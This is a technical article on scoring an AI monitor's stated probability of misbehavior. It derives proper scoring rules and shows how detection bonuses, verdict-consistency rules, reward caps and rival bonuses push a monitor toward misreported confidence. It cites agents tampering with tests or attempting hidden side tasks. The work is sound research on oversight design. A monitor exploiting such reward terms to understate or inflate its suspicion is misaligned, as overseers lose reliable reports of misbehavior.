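# Proper scoring rules for a monitor's confidence, and what added reward terms do to them

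## How a monitor's stated probability is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the outcome, and returns a numerical score for the forecaster. Meteorologists developed such rules to grade forecasts of rain, and economists and psychologists adopted them to find out what people believe. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can get the highest average score only by stating the probability they actually believe.

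The same rules can score a monitor, which is a model that reads another AI system's output or actions and judges whether that system misbehaved. Developers can train a monitor by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that get a high reward. If the reward is only a strictly proper score, the monitor gets the highest reward on average by stating the probability its evidence supports. But training rewards usually include other terms. A developer may also reward catching misbehavior, writing good explanations or producing output that a program can parse, and some of these terms make the reward higher for stating a different probability.

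### The outcome, the belief and the report

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gave its monitors one of three views of an agent's work. A monitor saw only the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), only its actions and final answer, or everything. The researchers generally use the full view in practice. Each case has an outcome y, which is 1 if the case was misbehavior and 0 if it was not. The monitor's information supports some probability of misbehavior, p, which we can call its "belief" without implying that it has an inner life. The probability that the monitor writes down is its stated probability, q. A report is honest if q = p, but nothing about a language model guarantees this.

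Scoring a monitor requires a label y for whether the agent misbehaved, and that label can be hard to determine. It is easy in some of the environments in *Monitoring Monitorability*. For example, the coding task is impossible, so if the tests pass, the agent must have tampered with them. In another environment, a judge model that is told about a hidden malicious side task classifies whether the agent seriously attempted it. In two environments, the monitors often flagged agents that had tried the side task and failed. The labels counted those agents as innocent, so the flags looked like false positives, and the researchers filtered out part of the data as a stopgap. A scoring rule uses only the label, so a monitor trained on labels like those would get the best expected score by stating the probability that the agent is *labeled* as misbehaving. That is therefore what p has to mean, and an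 "honest" p will reflect any faults in the labeling.

A stated probability lets whoever runs the system choose the alarm threshold, whereas a yes-or-no flag, though simpler to train, has a threshold built in. Suppose a missed sabotage is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Then it makes sense to raise the alarm whenever the probability of misbehavior exceeds 1 in 50, and if that ratio changes, the operator can move the threshold without retraining anything. As Guan and colleagues describe, researchers often instead choose a tolerable rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic and report what share of the misbehavior the monitor catches at that setting. Both approaches need a score with an adjustable threshold. Probabilities also let reviewers rank cases, so a team that can read 50 transcripts a day can pick the 50 most suspicious.

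We can also combine the probabilities that different monitors state. Suppose that 5% of all cases are misbehavior (the base rate), and that two monitors, one reading an agent's actions and the other its chain of thought, each state 0.2 for the same case. If their evidence is independent given whether the case is misbehavior, each report multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 4.75. One report raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, and both together raise them to about 1.19:1, a probability of 0.54. This calculation is correct only if each monitor states the probability its evidence supports. If the second monitor habitually states 0.2 when its evidence supports only the base rate of 0.05, its report adds no information, and the correct probability is still 0.2.

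### Two scores that pay for honesty

The two standard scores are rewards computed from q and y, written S(q,y), and higher is better. (Machine-learning papers often flip the sign and speak of losses.)

- The Brier score is −(q−y)².
- The logarithmic score is ln q if y = 1, and ln(1−q) if y = 0.

A monitor with belief p expects y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 with probability 1−p. Its expected Brier score for stating q is therefore

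−[p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²].

Multiplying out gives −[p − 2pq + q²], and adding and subtracting p² inside the bracket gives

−(q−p)² − p(1−p).

The second term does not contain q, so no report can change it. It lowers the expected score by p(1−p) because the case is uncertain, and this reduction is largest (0.25) when p = 0.5. The first term is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so q = p is the only best report. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, point out that the expected squared error includes p(1−p) as well as (q−p)². Even an honest monitor has an expected squared error of p(1−p), so a poor average score may mean only that the cases were hard.

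For the logarithmic score the expected reward is p ln q + (1−p) ln(1−q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1−p)/(1−q), which simplifies to

(p−q) / (q(1−q)).

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected reward climbs to a single peak at q = p. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes and the peak sits at the end of the range, again at q = p.)

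Suppose a monitor's evidence supports p = 0.2. The last column of the table adds a third reward, the negative absolute error −|q−y|, which looks as reasonable as the other two.

| Stated probability q | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected −\|q−y\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | −0.16 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −0.196 | −0.93 | −0.206 |
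| 0 | −0.20 | minus infinity | −0.20 |

Honest reporting has the highest expected score in the first two columns, but by very different margins. If a monitor thinks there is a 20% chance of misbehavior and reports 0, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.04. Its expected logarithmic score falls to negative infinity, because the misbehavior is real in a fifth of such cases and the monitor then receives ln 0.

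In the third column, the monitor scores best by reporting 0 instead of its actual probability, so the report shows none of its suspicion. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, uses the absolute error as its example of an improper rule, because the best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever p is below it. The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the error.

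Rewarding the monitor only for a correct verdict gives it no incentive to report its true probability. Suppose it earns 1 when q falls on the right side of one half and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.2, the monitor expects the same reward whether it reports 0.2, 0.4 or 0.001. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule like this proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report maximizes the expected reward but other reports can do equally well. A developer who trains on accuracy therefore can't assume that q is the monitor's true probability.

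### Every smooth proper rule has the same shape

Both proofs came down to a slope with the factor (p−q) in it: 2(p−q) for Brier and (p−q)/(q(1−q)) for the logarithmic score. That is no coincidence. Write S′(q,1) for the rate at which the reward changes with q when y = 1, and S′(q,0) for the same rate when y = 0. If honesty is best for a monitor with belief p, its expected reward must be flat at q = p:

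p S′(p,1) + (1−p) S′(p,0) = 0.

This has to hold for every p between 0 and 1. Rearranged, it means that S′(q,1)/(1−q) and −S′(q,0)/q are equal at every point q. Call their common value w(q). Then

S′(q,1) = (1−q)w(q)  and  S′(q,0) = −q·w(q),

and the expected slope for a monitor with belief p is p(1−q)w(q) − (1−p)q·w(q), which is just

(p−q)w(q).

If w is positive, the expected reward rises until q = p and falls after it. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the theorem that a differentiable rule is proper if and only if it has this form for some nonnegative weight function w. In a strictly proper rule, w can be zero at isolated points but not over a whole interval, because all reports in that interval would earn the same reward.

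The Brier score has w(q) = 2. Reid and Williamson list 1 because they halve the squared error. The logarithmic score has w(q) = 1/(q(1−q)). Choosing a smooth proper rule therefore means choosing a function w.

The weight w(c) has a concrete meaning for alarms. If a false alarm carries a loss of c and a miss carries a loss of 1−c, raising the alarm has an expected loss of c(1−p) and staying silent has an expected loss of (1−c)p. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when p exceeds the threshold c. The monitor, however, has to state q before c is known. Buja and colleagues, building on a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989, show that every proper rule is a mixture of these threshold problems, with weight w(c) on threshold c. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Its weight is 4 at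 a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01.

This matters for a monitor because misbehavior is often rare and useful thresholds are often low. If p = 0.02 and the monitor states 0.001, an alarm set at 1 in 100 stays silent when it should sound. The Brier score penalizes that report by 0.00036 relative to an honest one, the same penalty it gives for stating 0.481 when p = 0.5, an error that would change hardly any decisions. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error by 0.041 and the second by 0.0007, a ratio of nearly 57. Buja and colleagues see the logarithmic score's heavy reliance on extreme probabilities as a drawback, one that has caused trouble in logistic regression. They recommend tailoring, which means choosing a w that concentrates around the threshold that matters. They expect tailoring to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, that cannot fit the true probabilities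 everywhere, and to help flexible models less.

The choice of proper rule can matter even for a model as flexible as a language model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares language models trained to forecast real-world yes-or-no events under five proper rules. The rules share the same incentive for honesty, and overall accuracy differed fairly little. But the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was also best at telling events from non-events, while the model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The ordering might well change for monitors, which judge agent transcripts rather than news events. The result still fits the theory that all strictly proper rules have the same optimal report but differ in which errors they push a model to fix first.

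### Where the theorem came from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau described forecasters who had taken to "hedging" or "playing the system," a problem that will sound familiar to anyone who trains models on rewards. They did this because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a squared-error penalty for probabilities that sums over both answers, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one-number form.

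Brier's example has ten forecasts and three rainy days. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who can't tell rainy days from dry ones does best to say 0.3 every day, which scores 0.42. Saying 0.2 every day would score 0.44. It is unclear whether Brier proved that his rule is strictly proper. The economist Kim Border writes in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that people generally credit Brier with the proof, but that he himself finds Brier's argument hard to follow. The question matters little, because the modern proof takes two lines. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952.

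John McCarthy stated the general result in 1956 without proving it: strictly proper rules correspond to strictly convex functions. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalized it using convex analysis, and Border credits them with the full proof. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, addressed the same problem for exams in which a student states a probability for each answer. They wanted the student to maximize the expected score if and only if the stated probabilities match what the student believes. They derived the necessary and sufficient condition for questions with two possible answers, and Reid and Williamson trace the w(q) form back to them. A monitor's question also has two possible answers, so their condition applies to it.

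Leonard Savage explained in 1971 why proper scoring involves convexity. Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest monitor with belief p. For Brier this is −p(1−p), a shallow curve with its minimum at p = 0.5. For a fixed report q, the expected reward p·S(q,1) + (1−p)·S(q,0) is a straight line in p that touches G at p = q, where the report is honest. If G curves upward everywhere, the line lies below it at every other point, and the gap is the expected reward the monitor loses by reporting q instead of p. In a 2007 journal article that is now the standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's version rigorous and extended the theorem to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity. For a yes-or-no event their formulas are S(q,1) = G(q) + (1−q)G′(q) and S(q,0) = G(q) − qG′(q). Differentiating them gives the earlier form with w = G″, so the weight function is the curvature of G.

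### Calibration and discrimination

The average score over many cases combines calibration and discrimination, which a user of the monitor may want to judge separately. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated, a fifth of the cases it gives a probability of 0.2 are misbehavior. *Discrimination* is how well the stated probabilities separate misbehavior from innocent cases.

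The Brier score splits exactly into the two. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. For each case let f be the share of misbehavior in its group, and let b be the base rate over all cases. Within a group the earlier identity applies with f in place of p, so the group's average reward is −(q−f)² − f(1−f). The average of f(1−f) over all cases equals b(1−b) minus the average of (f−b)². Putting these together,

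average Brier reward = −average of (q−f)² + average of (f−b)² − b(1−b).

The first term is the calibration loss. The second rewards discrimination, since it grows as the groups' misbehavior rates move further from the base rate. The third depends only on the mix of cases. An invented example shows how a monitor can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are misbehavior. Monitor A cannot tell these 100 from the rest. Monitors B and C both pick out the same 200 cases as suspicious, including 80 of the 100 misbehavior cases.

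| Monitor | Stated probabilities | Calibration loss | Discrimination | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 on every case | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.4 on the suspicious 200, 0.025 on the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| C | 0.9 on the suspicious 200, 0.3 on the rest | 0.1105 | 0.0225 | −0.178 |

C ranks the cases in the same order as B, so a reviewer working from the top of the list would find no difference between them. But C's Brier score is much worse than that of A, which gives every case the same number. Relabeling C's 0.9 as 0.4 and its 0.3 as 0.025 would turn C into B, but no relabeling can turn A into B, because A's output doesn't distinguish between cases.

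Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened, found that the forecast and observed probabilities were related, and advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. He added that a good match between the two probabilities is not enough to make forecasts useful, and that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0 or 1.

Many machine-learning papers measure only the first half, using expected calibration error, which sorts the stated probabilities into bins and averages the gap between the stated and observed rates. Monitor A gets a perfect result on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), citing work by Ferrer and Ramos, objects that the statistic depends on an arbitrary choice of bins and is not a proper scoring rule. The guide also notes that every strictly proper rule, not just Brier's, splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part. Expected calibration error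 is therefore fine for diagnosis but a poor training objective.

By contrast, some scores are only meant to rank cases. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models from their internal signals, does not report a Brier score for its detectors because its results depend only on the order of the scores. The detectors' training also gave extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts the scale of their output. According to the paper, anyone who needs a probability would have to add a separate calibration stage and validate it. The same caution is useful for monitors generally, because a number between 0 and 1 looks like a probability even when it hasn't been calibrated.

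### When the reward contains more than the score

A *composite reward* has the form

λS(q,y) + T,

where S is a scoring rule, λ is its weight (a positive number), and T stands for one or more added terms. ("Composite" means something else in Reid and Williamson's title, a proper loss joined to a function that turns a model's raw output into a probability.) A *detection bonus* is an added term that pays the monitor for flagging real misbehavior. *Explanation credit* pays for the quality of its written reasons. A *format term* rewards or penalizes the layout of the output, usually so that a program can find q in it.

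Some additions keep a rule strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery observe that a sum of strictly proper rules is strictly proper, and adding a reward that doesn't depend on the monitor's stated probability q doesn't change which q is best. Other changes can make a rule improper. To compare forecasts from easy and difficult seasons, meteorologists often use a "skill score," which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, and so can reward a dishonest forecast, even when the underlying score is proper.

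Added terms do damage easily because the expected score is almost flat near its peak. At p = 0.2, the honest report has an expected Brier reward of −0.16, and a report of 0.25 has one of −0.1625. With λ = 1, any added term whose expected value is more than 0.0025 higher at 0.25 than at 0.2 makes 0.25 the better report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) bases an impossibility result about AI agents on this fragility, which it presents as a corollary of the classical theorems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* claims that training on proper scoring rules entirely avoids the harm to calibration that comes from training on human preferences. That may be right for a reward that consists of the proper score alone. For a composite reward, it depends on whether the expected value of T varies with q.

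Developers can respond in three ways. They can choose the added terms so that the combined reward stays proper, with q = p as the unique best report. They can reward the number separately, so that rewards for catches and explanations don't affect the training that shapes q. Or they can let training distort the number and correct it afterwards using cases with known outcomes. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for a model that grades answers, and a single rescaling constant brought its already reasonable probabilities close to perfect calibration. This kind of correction can repair monitor C, but not monitor A, whose stated probabilities lack the information it needs.

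## What an added reward term must satisfy to keep reports honest

An added term can depend on the stated probability q and still leave honest reporting as the monitor's best policy. Honest reporting depends on whether the monitor can raise the term's expected value by moving q slightly away from its belief p.

### The condition on the added term

Write the added term as T(q,y), and suppose that it changes smoothly with q. Let T′(q,1) be its rate of change when the case is misbehavior, and T′(q,0) its rate of change when the case is innocent. The scoring rule contributes λ(p−q)w(q) to the slope of the expected reward, where w is the rule's weight function. The whole slope is therefore

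λ(p−q)w(q) + p·T′(q,1) + (1−p)·T′(q,0).

At the honest report, q = p, the first part is zero. The expected reward can only peak there if the rest is zero as well:

p·T′(p,1) + (1−p)·T′(p,0) = 0.

Honesty has to be best whatever the monitor believes, so this must hold for every p between 0 and 1. Call the left side D(p). A monitor with belief p gains by overstating the probability of misbehavior if D(p) is positive, and by understating it if D(p) is negative.

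The weight λ does not appear in the condition, so a developer can't satisfy it by increasing λ. Under the Brier score, a monitor that moves its report a distance d from p loses λd². If it moves in the direction that the added term favors, it gains about |D(p)|·d, which is larger than the loss when d is small enough. With λ = 100 and D(p) = 0.2, a monitor that moves its report by 0.001 in that direction loses 0.0001 and gains about 0.0002.

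A flat slope could also mark a minimum, so there is a second requirement. If the condition holds for every p, the argument that gave proper rules their common shape applies to T too, and there is a function v(q) such that T′(q,1) = (1−q)v(q) and T′(q,0) = −q·v(q). The slope of the whole expected reward is then

(p−q)[λw(q) + v(q)].

The bracket is the total weight function. If it is positive, the honest report is the unique best one. Here λ matters because v can be negative. For example, the artificial term T = 0.5(q−y)² rewards the monitor for being wrong and has v = −1. If it is added to a Brier score weighted by λ = 1, the total weight is 2 − 1 = 1, so the honest report is still best, though the incentive is half as strong. With λ = 0.4, the total weight is −0.2, and the honest report becomes the worst one.

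These two requirements leave a developer little freedom. Once the developer chooses how T varies with q on misbehavior cases, the condition fixes how T varies with q on innocent cases: T′(q,0) = −T′(q,1)·q/(1−q). A term that rewards a higher q when the agent misbehaved must also penalize a higher q when it didn't, at exactly this rate.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove an equivalent result for language models that answer a question and state their confidence c in the answer. The model earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Their theorem requires a single function h, never positive, with f′(c) = (c−1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c), so −h is the total weight function. They place the condition on the whole reward, which allows the payment for a right answer to vary with the stated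 confidence. (Their theorem has a further clause about the choice of answer, which belongs with correctness rewards.)

### How far the report moves

When D(p) is not zero, the monitor does best where the pull of the added term balances the pull of the scoring rule. For an added term that is small compared with λS, the report moves by approximately D(p)/(λw(p)). The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere and the logarithmic score has a weight of 1/(p(1−p)), so the shifts are

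- D(p)/(2λ) under the Brier score, and
- D(p)·p(1−p)/λ under the logarithmic score.

Suppose a developer adds −0.2·|q−y|, a mild extra penalty for being far from the truth. Tan and colleagues describe a similar 2026 proposal by Ma and colleagues, in which the reward is the negative absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. They point out that this is not a proper score.

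The added term rises with q at a rate of 0.2 when the case is misbehavior and falls at the same rate when it is innocent, so D(p) = 0.2p − 0.2(1−p) = 0.2(2p−1). With λ = 1, the Brier formula gives a shift of 0.1(2p−1), so a monitor with a belief of 0.1 reports 0.02, and one with a belief of 0.8 reports 0.86. The formula is exact here because neither the Brier weight nor the slopes of the added term change with q. The table shows the best report for three beliefs.

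| Belief p | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 10 | Brier, λ = 100 | Logarithmic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.818 |

The operator described earlier raises the alarm when the monitor reports a probability above 1 in 50. With λ = 1 under the Brier score, the alarm doesn't go off until the monitor's belief reaches 0.1, five times the intended threshold. The monitor reports 0 for every belief below 1/12, so the operator can't rank those cases. If misbehavior is rare, most of the traffic could be in that range.

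Raising λ shrinks the shift in proportion but never removes it. At λ = 10, a monitor with a belief of 0.1 reports 0.092, which hardly matters, but one with a belief of 0.02 reports 0.010, half of what it should. At λ = 100, the distortion is too small to matter for most purposes. A monitor that can only state whole percentages would usually give the same answer as an honest one, since the best Brier report is the allowed value closest to the shifted optimum. However, the added term then has very little weight relative to the score, so it has little influence on whatever the developer added it to improve.

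The logarithmic column holds exact solutions. The approximate formula gives close values of 0.016, 0.086 and 0.819. Part of the logarithmic score's advantage is scale, since its weight is twice the Brier score's even at p = 0.5. The rest comes from its steepness near 0 and 1, which also prevents the best report from ever reaching 0. Clipping the score to limit the penalty for extreme errors removes some of that protection.

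Added terms can also jump. A bonus might begin only when q reaches some cutoff c. Suppose that crossing c raises the reward by J₁ if the case is misbehavior and by J₀ if it is innocent (either number may be negative). A monitor whose belief is exactly c must then be indifferent about crossing, which gives

c·J₁ + (1−c)·J₀ = 0.

This is the same condition with jumps in place of slopes.

### Three kinds of added term

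Some added terms don't depend on q, such as a fixed penalty for output that a program can't parse, or a fixed reward for a correct verdict that the monitor writes separately from the probability. Their slopes in q are zero, so they meet the condition. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves this for a fixed reward for correct answers, given to models that also state their confidence. Such a term is harmless only when we consider q by itself, because it can still change what else the model writes. Tan and colleagues show that some mixtures of accuracy reward and score lead a model to give a wrong answer on purpose.

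Other terms depend on q directly, as the absolute-error penalty does. Most of them fail the condition, and the formulas above give the size and direction of the resulting distortion.

The easiest terms to overlook reward some other output that must agree with q. Suppose the monitor also writes a verdict, "flag" or "clear," and receives 0.2 when the verdict matches the outcome. If it can choose either verdict, a monitor with belief 0.3 writes "clear," expects 0.14 from the verdict, and loses nothing by stating 0.3. Now suppose the developer requires the monitor to flag every case to which it gives a probability of 0.1 or more. Stating 0.3 then forces the verdict "flag," which has an expected reward of only 0.06. If the monitor instead states a number just below 0.1, it can write "clear" and gain 0.08, while under the Brier score with λ = 1 the lower report reduces its expected reward by only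 about 0.04. By the same calculation, a monitor with any belief from 0.1 to about 0.35 does best by reporting just below 0.1.

The verdict reward and the consistency rule do this damage only in combination. The verdict reward doesn't depend on q, and the consistency rule adds no reward, but together they create a jump at c = 0.1 with J₁ = 0.2 and J₀ = −0.2, so 0.1·0.2 − 0.9·0.2 is −0.16 instead of zero. If the developer had put the cutoff at 0.5, the two parts would cancel and the same verdict reward would do no harm. To find such terms, a developer has to check which outputs constrain one another as well as the reward formula. Written explanations raise the same problem in a less clear-cut form, because a grader may expect the explanation to express as much concern as the reported confidence implies.

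### Outside stakes and risk aversion

Decision analysts met these problems long before language models were trained on scores, because a human expert's own stake in the outcome acts as an added reward term. For example, a farmer who forecasts drought loses income if the drought comes. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability from an expert with such a stake, and works out which report maximizes the expert's expected utility under each.

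Their first result is that an expert who values money linearly, so that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, reports her belief under all three procedures, whether or not she has a stake in the event. This agrees with the condition on T, because the stake depends on y and not on q.

The answer changes if an extra dollar is worth less to her when she is already richer, which is what economists mean by risk aversion. Let u be her utility for money, and let R₁ and R₀ be what she ends up with if the event happens and if it doesn't. At the honest report, the slope of her expected utility is

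λp(1−p)w(p)·[u′(R₁) − u′(R₀)].

The bracket is zero when utility is linear. For a risk-averse expert, it is zero only if she ends up equally rich under either outcome. Otherwise she adjusts her report to shift money toward the outcome in which she is poorer. A farmer who fears drought therefore overstates its probability as a little insurance, provided the loss is large compared with the payments from the score.

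Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that under risk aversion, a bonus paid when the event occurs lowers the reported probability for every smooth proper rule. They tested this on people who forecast the roll of two ten-sided dice and were paid by a quadratic rule. Participants with a stake in the event reported significantly lower probabilities. When Armantier and Treich also let people bet on the event, their theory predicted that the best report would be the same across a range of beliefs, so the report would not reveal which of those beliefs a person held.

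Risk aversion distorts reports even when the reporter has no outside stake in the outcome. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success and earns 100[1 − (q−y)²]. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it to the honest report. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that risk aversion pulls reports on yes-or-no events toward 0.5 whenever the score treats the two outcomes symmetrically, and that the pull grows with risk aversion.

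They also solve one case exactly. For the logarithmic score with weight λ and the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more risk aversion, the best report satisfies

q/(1−q) = [p/(1−p)]^(1/(1+αλ)).

With α = 1 and λ = 1, the expert reports the square root of her true odds, so a belief of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.25, and a belief of 0.02 becomes 0.125. Raising λ to 10 turns 0.1 into 0.45, because larger payments expose her to more risk. In contrast, raising λ reduces the distortion from an added term. For some other utility functions, larger payments reduce the distortion from risk, and for others they leave it unchanged. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, higher payments increased the bias, while people who were paid nothing for accuracy gave less biased but noisier answers.

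Reinforcement learning, at least in its idealized form, maximizes expected reward, so the monitor is like an expert with linear utility and the bracket vanishes. A developer can bring it back by applying a curved function or a cap to the total reward. Suppose the monitor earns 1 − (q−y)², plus a fixed 0.5 on every misbehavior case regardless of its report, and the developer caps the total at 1. On a misbehavior case, any report above about 0.29 now earns the maximum, while on an innocent case a higher report still lowers the reward. A monitor that believes 0.8 therefore does best to state 0.29, and so does one that believes 0.4. Without the cap, the bonus would have been harmless because it doesn't depend on q.

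Economists have two main remedies for risk aversion. The first is to adjust the payments so that a proper score comes out in units of utility, which requires the designer to know the expert's utility function. Liu and Saona characterize all the rules that work for a known α, and show that a fixed payment rule that is proper for every α can reveal little more than which outcome the expert thinks more likely. The second is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, because an expert's expected utility is linear in her chance of winning, however she feels about money. Kadane and Winkler found that their lottery procedure keeps reports honest under nonlinear utility, but only if the expert has no outside stake in the event. For experts who might have one, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) proposes an extra choice between two lotteries, which reveals whether the report departs from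 the belief and in which direction.

### A bonus for beating rivals

Forecasters often care about their rank as well as their score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* with a reward that combines a proper score and a bonus for doing better than a rival. They conclude that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate reported probabilities toward 0 or 1.

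An example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival believes 0.9. If both report honestly, she wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins whenever it happens, with a probability of 0.8. If her reward also includes a Brier score with weight λ, exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.01λ but raises her chance of the bonus for winning by 0.6, so any bonus larger than λ/60 makes it worthwhile. The jump condition fails because crossing the rival's 0.9 adds the bonus if the event happens and removes it if it doesn't, and these changes do not cancel in expectation at a belief of 0.9.

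People do act on this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modeled his competitors' likely submissions along with the games and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The incentive typically favors more extreme reports, but not always. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a skilled forecaster who expects to be well ahead makes her reports less extreme. This lowers her expected score but protects her lead by reducing the variance.

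A reward can compare a forecaster with her rivals and still keep her report honest. Witkowski and colleagues build on a scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak that pays each forecaster her own proper score minus the average score of the others. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on her own report q, so it doesn't change which report is best for her. Dividing her score by the sum of everyone's scores breaks honesty, because the divisor can differ between the two outcomes.

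### Paying the expert for a known interest

An expert may also care about what happens after the report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) considers a company that asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell. The company will fund development if her number is high enough, which benefits her division. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, funding is worth 0.1 to her whether or not the product sells, and the company pays her a Brier score with λ = 1. She gains by inflating her report if her belief is less than √0.1 ≈ 0.32 below the threshold, so she reports 0.5 whenever her belief is between about 0.18 and 0.5.

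Boutilier's answer is a *compensation rule*. The company pays her a proper score minus whatever the resulting decision is worth to her:

payment = S(q,y) − b(decision, y),

where b is her benefit from that decision given the outcome. She then collects b from the decision and S − b from the company, which leaves her with S. He proves that every proper payment rule in this setting has this form.

To use the rule, the company must know her benefit from every possible decision under every outcome. It does not need to know her beliefs, and it need not reveal its threshold in advance, as long as she can later verify which decision it took. The rule may also leave her with a negative expected payment, so a human expert might decline to take part, which a monitor in training cannot do.

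If the company knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, the rule no longer guarantees honesty, but Boutilier shows that she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the company picks its estimate at the same relative position in every range. If the company deducts 0.07 when funding is really worth 0.10, the remaining 0.03 still leads her to inflate her reports for beliefs from about 0.33 upward. Removing 70% of the outside interest therefore removes only 45% of the range in which she misreports. Boutilier suggests making the score curve most sharply around the decision thresholds, where misreports do harm. Buja and colleagues recommend similar tailoring for statistical models.

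When the designer knows nothing about the experts' outside interests, no payment rule can guarantee honest reports. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that for any finite budget there are beliefs for which the experts' reports distort the decision. The guaranteed minimum distortion is proportional to the size of the outside interests divided by the budget. This ratio plays the same role as D(p)/λ does for a monitor, and a larger budget reduces the distortion without eliminating it.

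A developer who writes the added term is better placed than Boutilier's company, because the interest is written in the code. Deducting all of T would leave only the scoring rule and defeat the purpose of adding T. A smaller correction K(q) is enough, provided it does not depend on the outcome and its slope is −D(q). The combined term T + K then meets the condition at every belief, and the reward is strictly proper as long as λw(q) + T′(q,1) − T′(q,0) is positive. For the absolute-error penalty, the correction is K(q) = 0.2q(1−q). The sum is −0.2(1−q) + 0.2q(1−q) = −0.2(1−q)² on a misbehavior case and −0.2q² on an innocent case, so the corrected penalty is a Brier score with a weight of 0.2.

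This works only if the developer can write down how T varies with q. When another model grades the monitor's explanation, nobody knows exactly how the grade would change if the monitor stated a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The developer can estimate the change by having the grader score the same explanation with different stated confidences, but any error in that estimate remains in the reward as an uncorrected D(p).

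## Detection bonuses and false-alarm penalties

Developers train monitors to catch misbehavior, so many will want to add a detection bonus, often with a penalty for false alarms. These terms are simple enough that we can calculate the best report exactly. The designs and numbers below are invented examples. Each design starts from a Brier score with weight λ = 1.

### Credit in proportion to the stated probability

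Suppose the monitor earns an extra Bq when the case is misbehavior and loses Cq when it is innocent. The expected slope of this term is Bp − C(1−p), and the Brier score's weight function is 2, so the best report is

q = p + (Bp − C(1−p))/2,

or the nearer end of the range if this falls below 0 or above 1.

With B = 0.5 and C = 0, the best report is 1.25p, so beliefs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 become reports of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a belief of 0.8, the expected reward is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.20 for a report of 1. The monitor also reports 1 for every belief above 0.8, so a case it considers 80% likely to be misbehavior gets the same report as one it is certain about. Giving the same report to cases with different beliefs is called *pooling*. With the logarithmic score, the same three beliefs become reports of 0.217, 0.449 and 0.851, and the monitor reports 1 only when it is certain.

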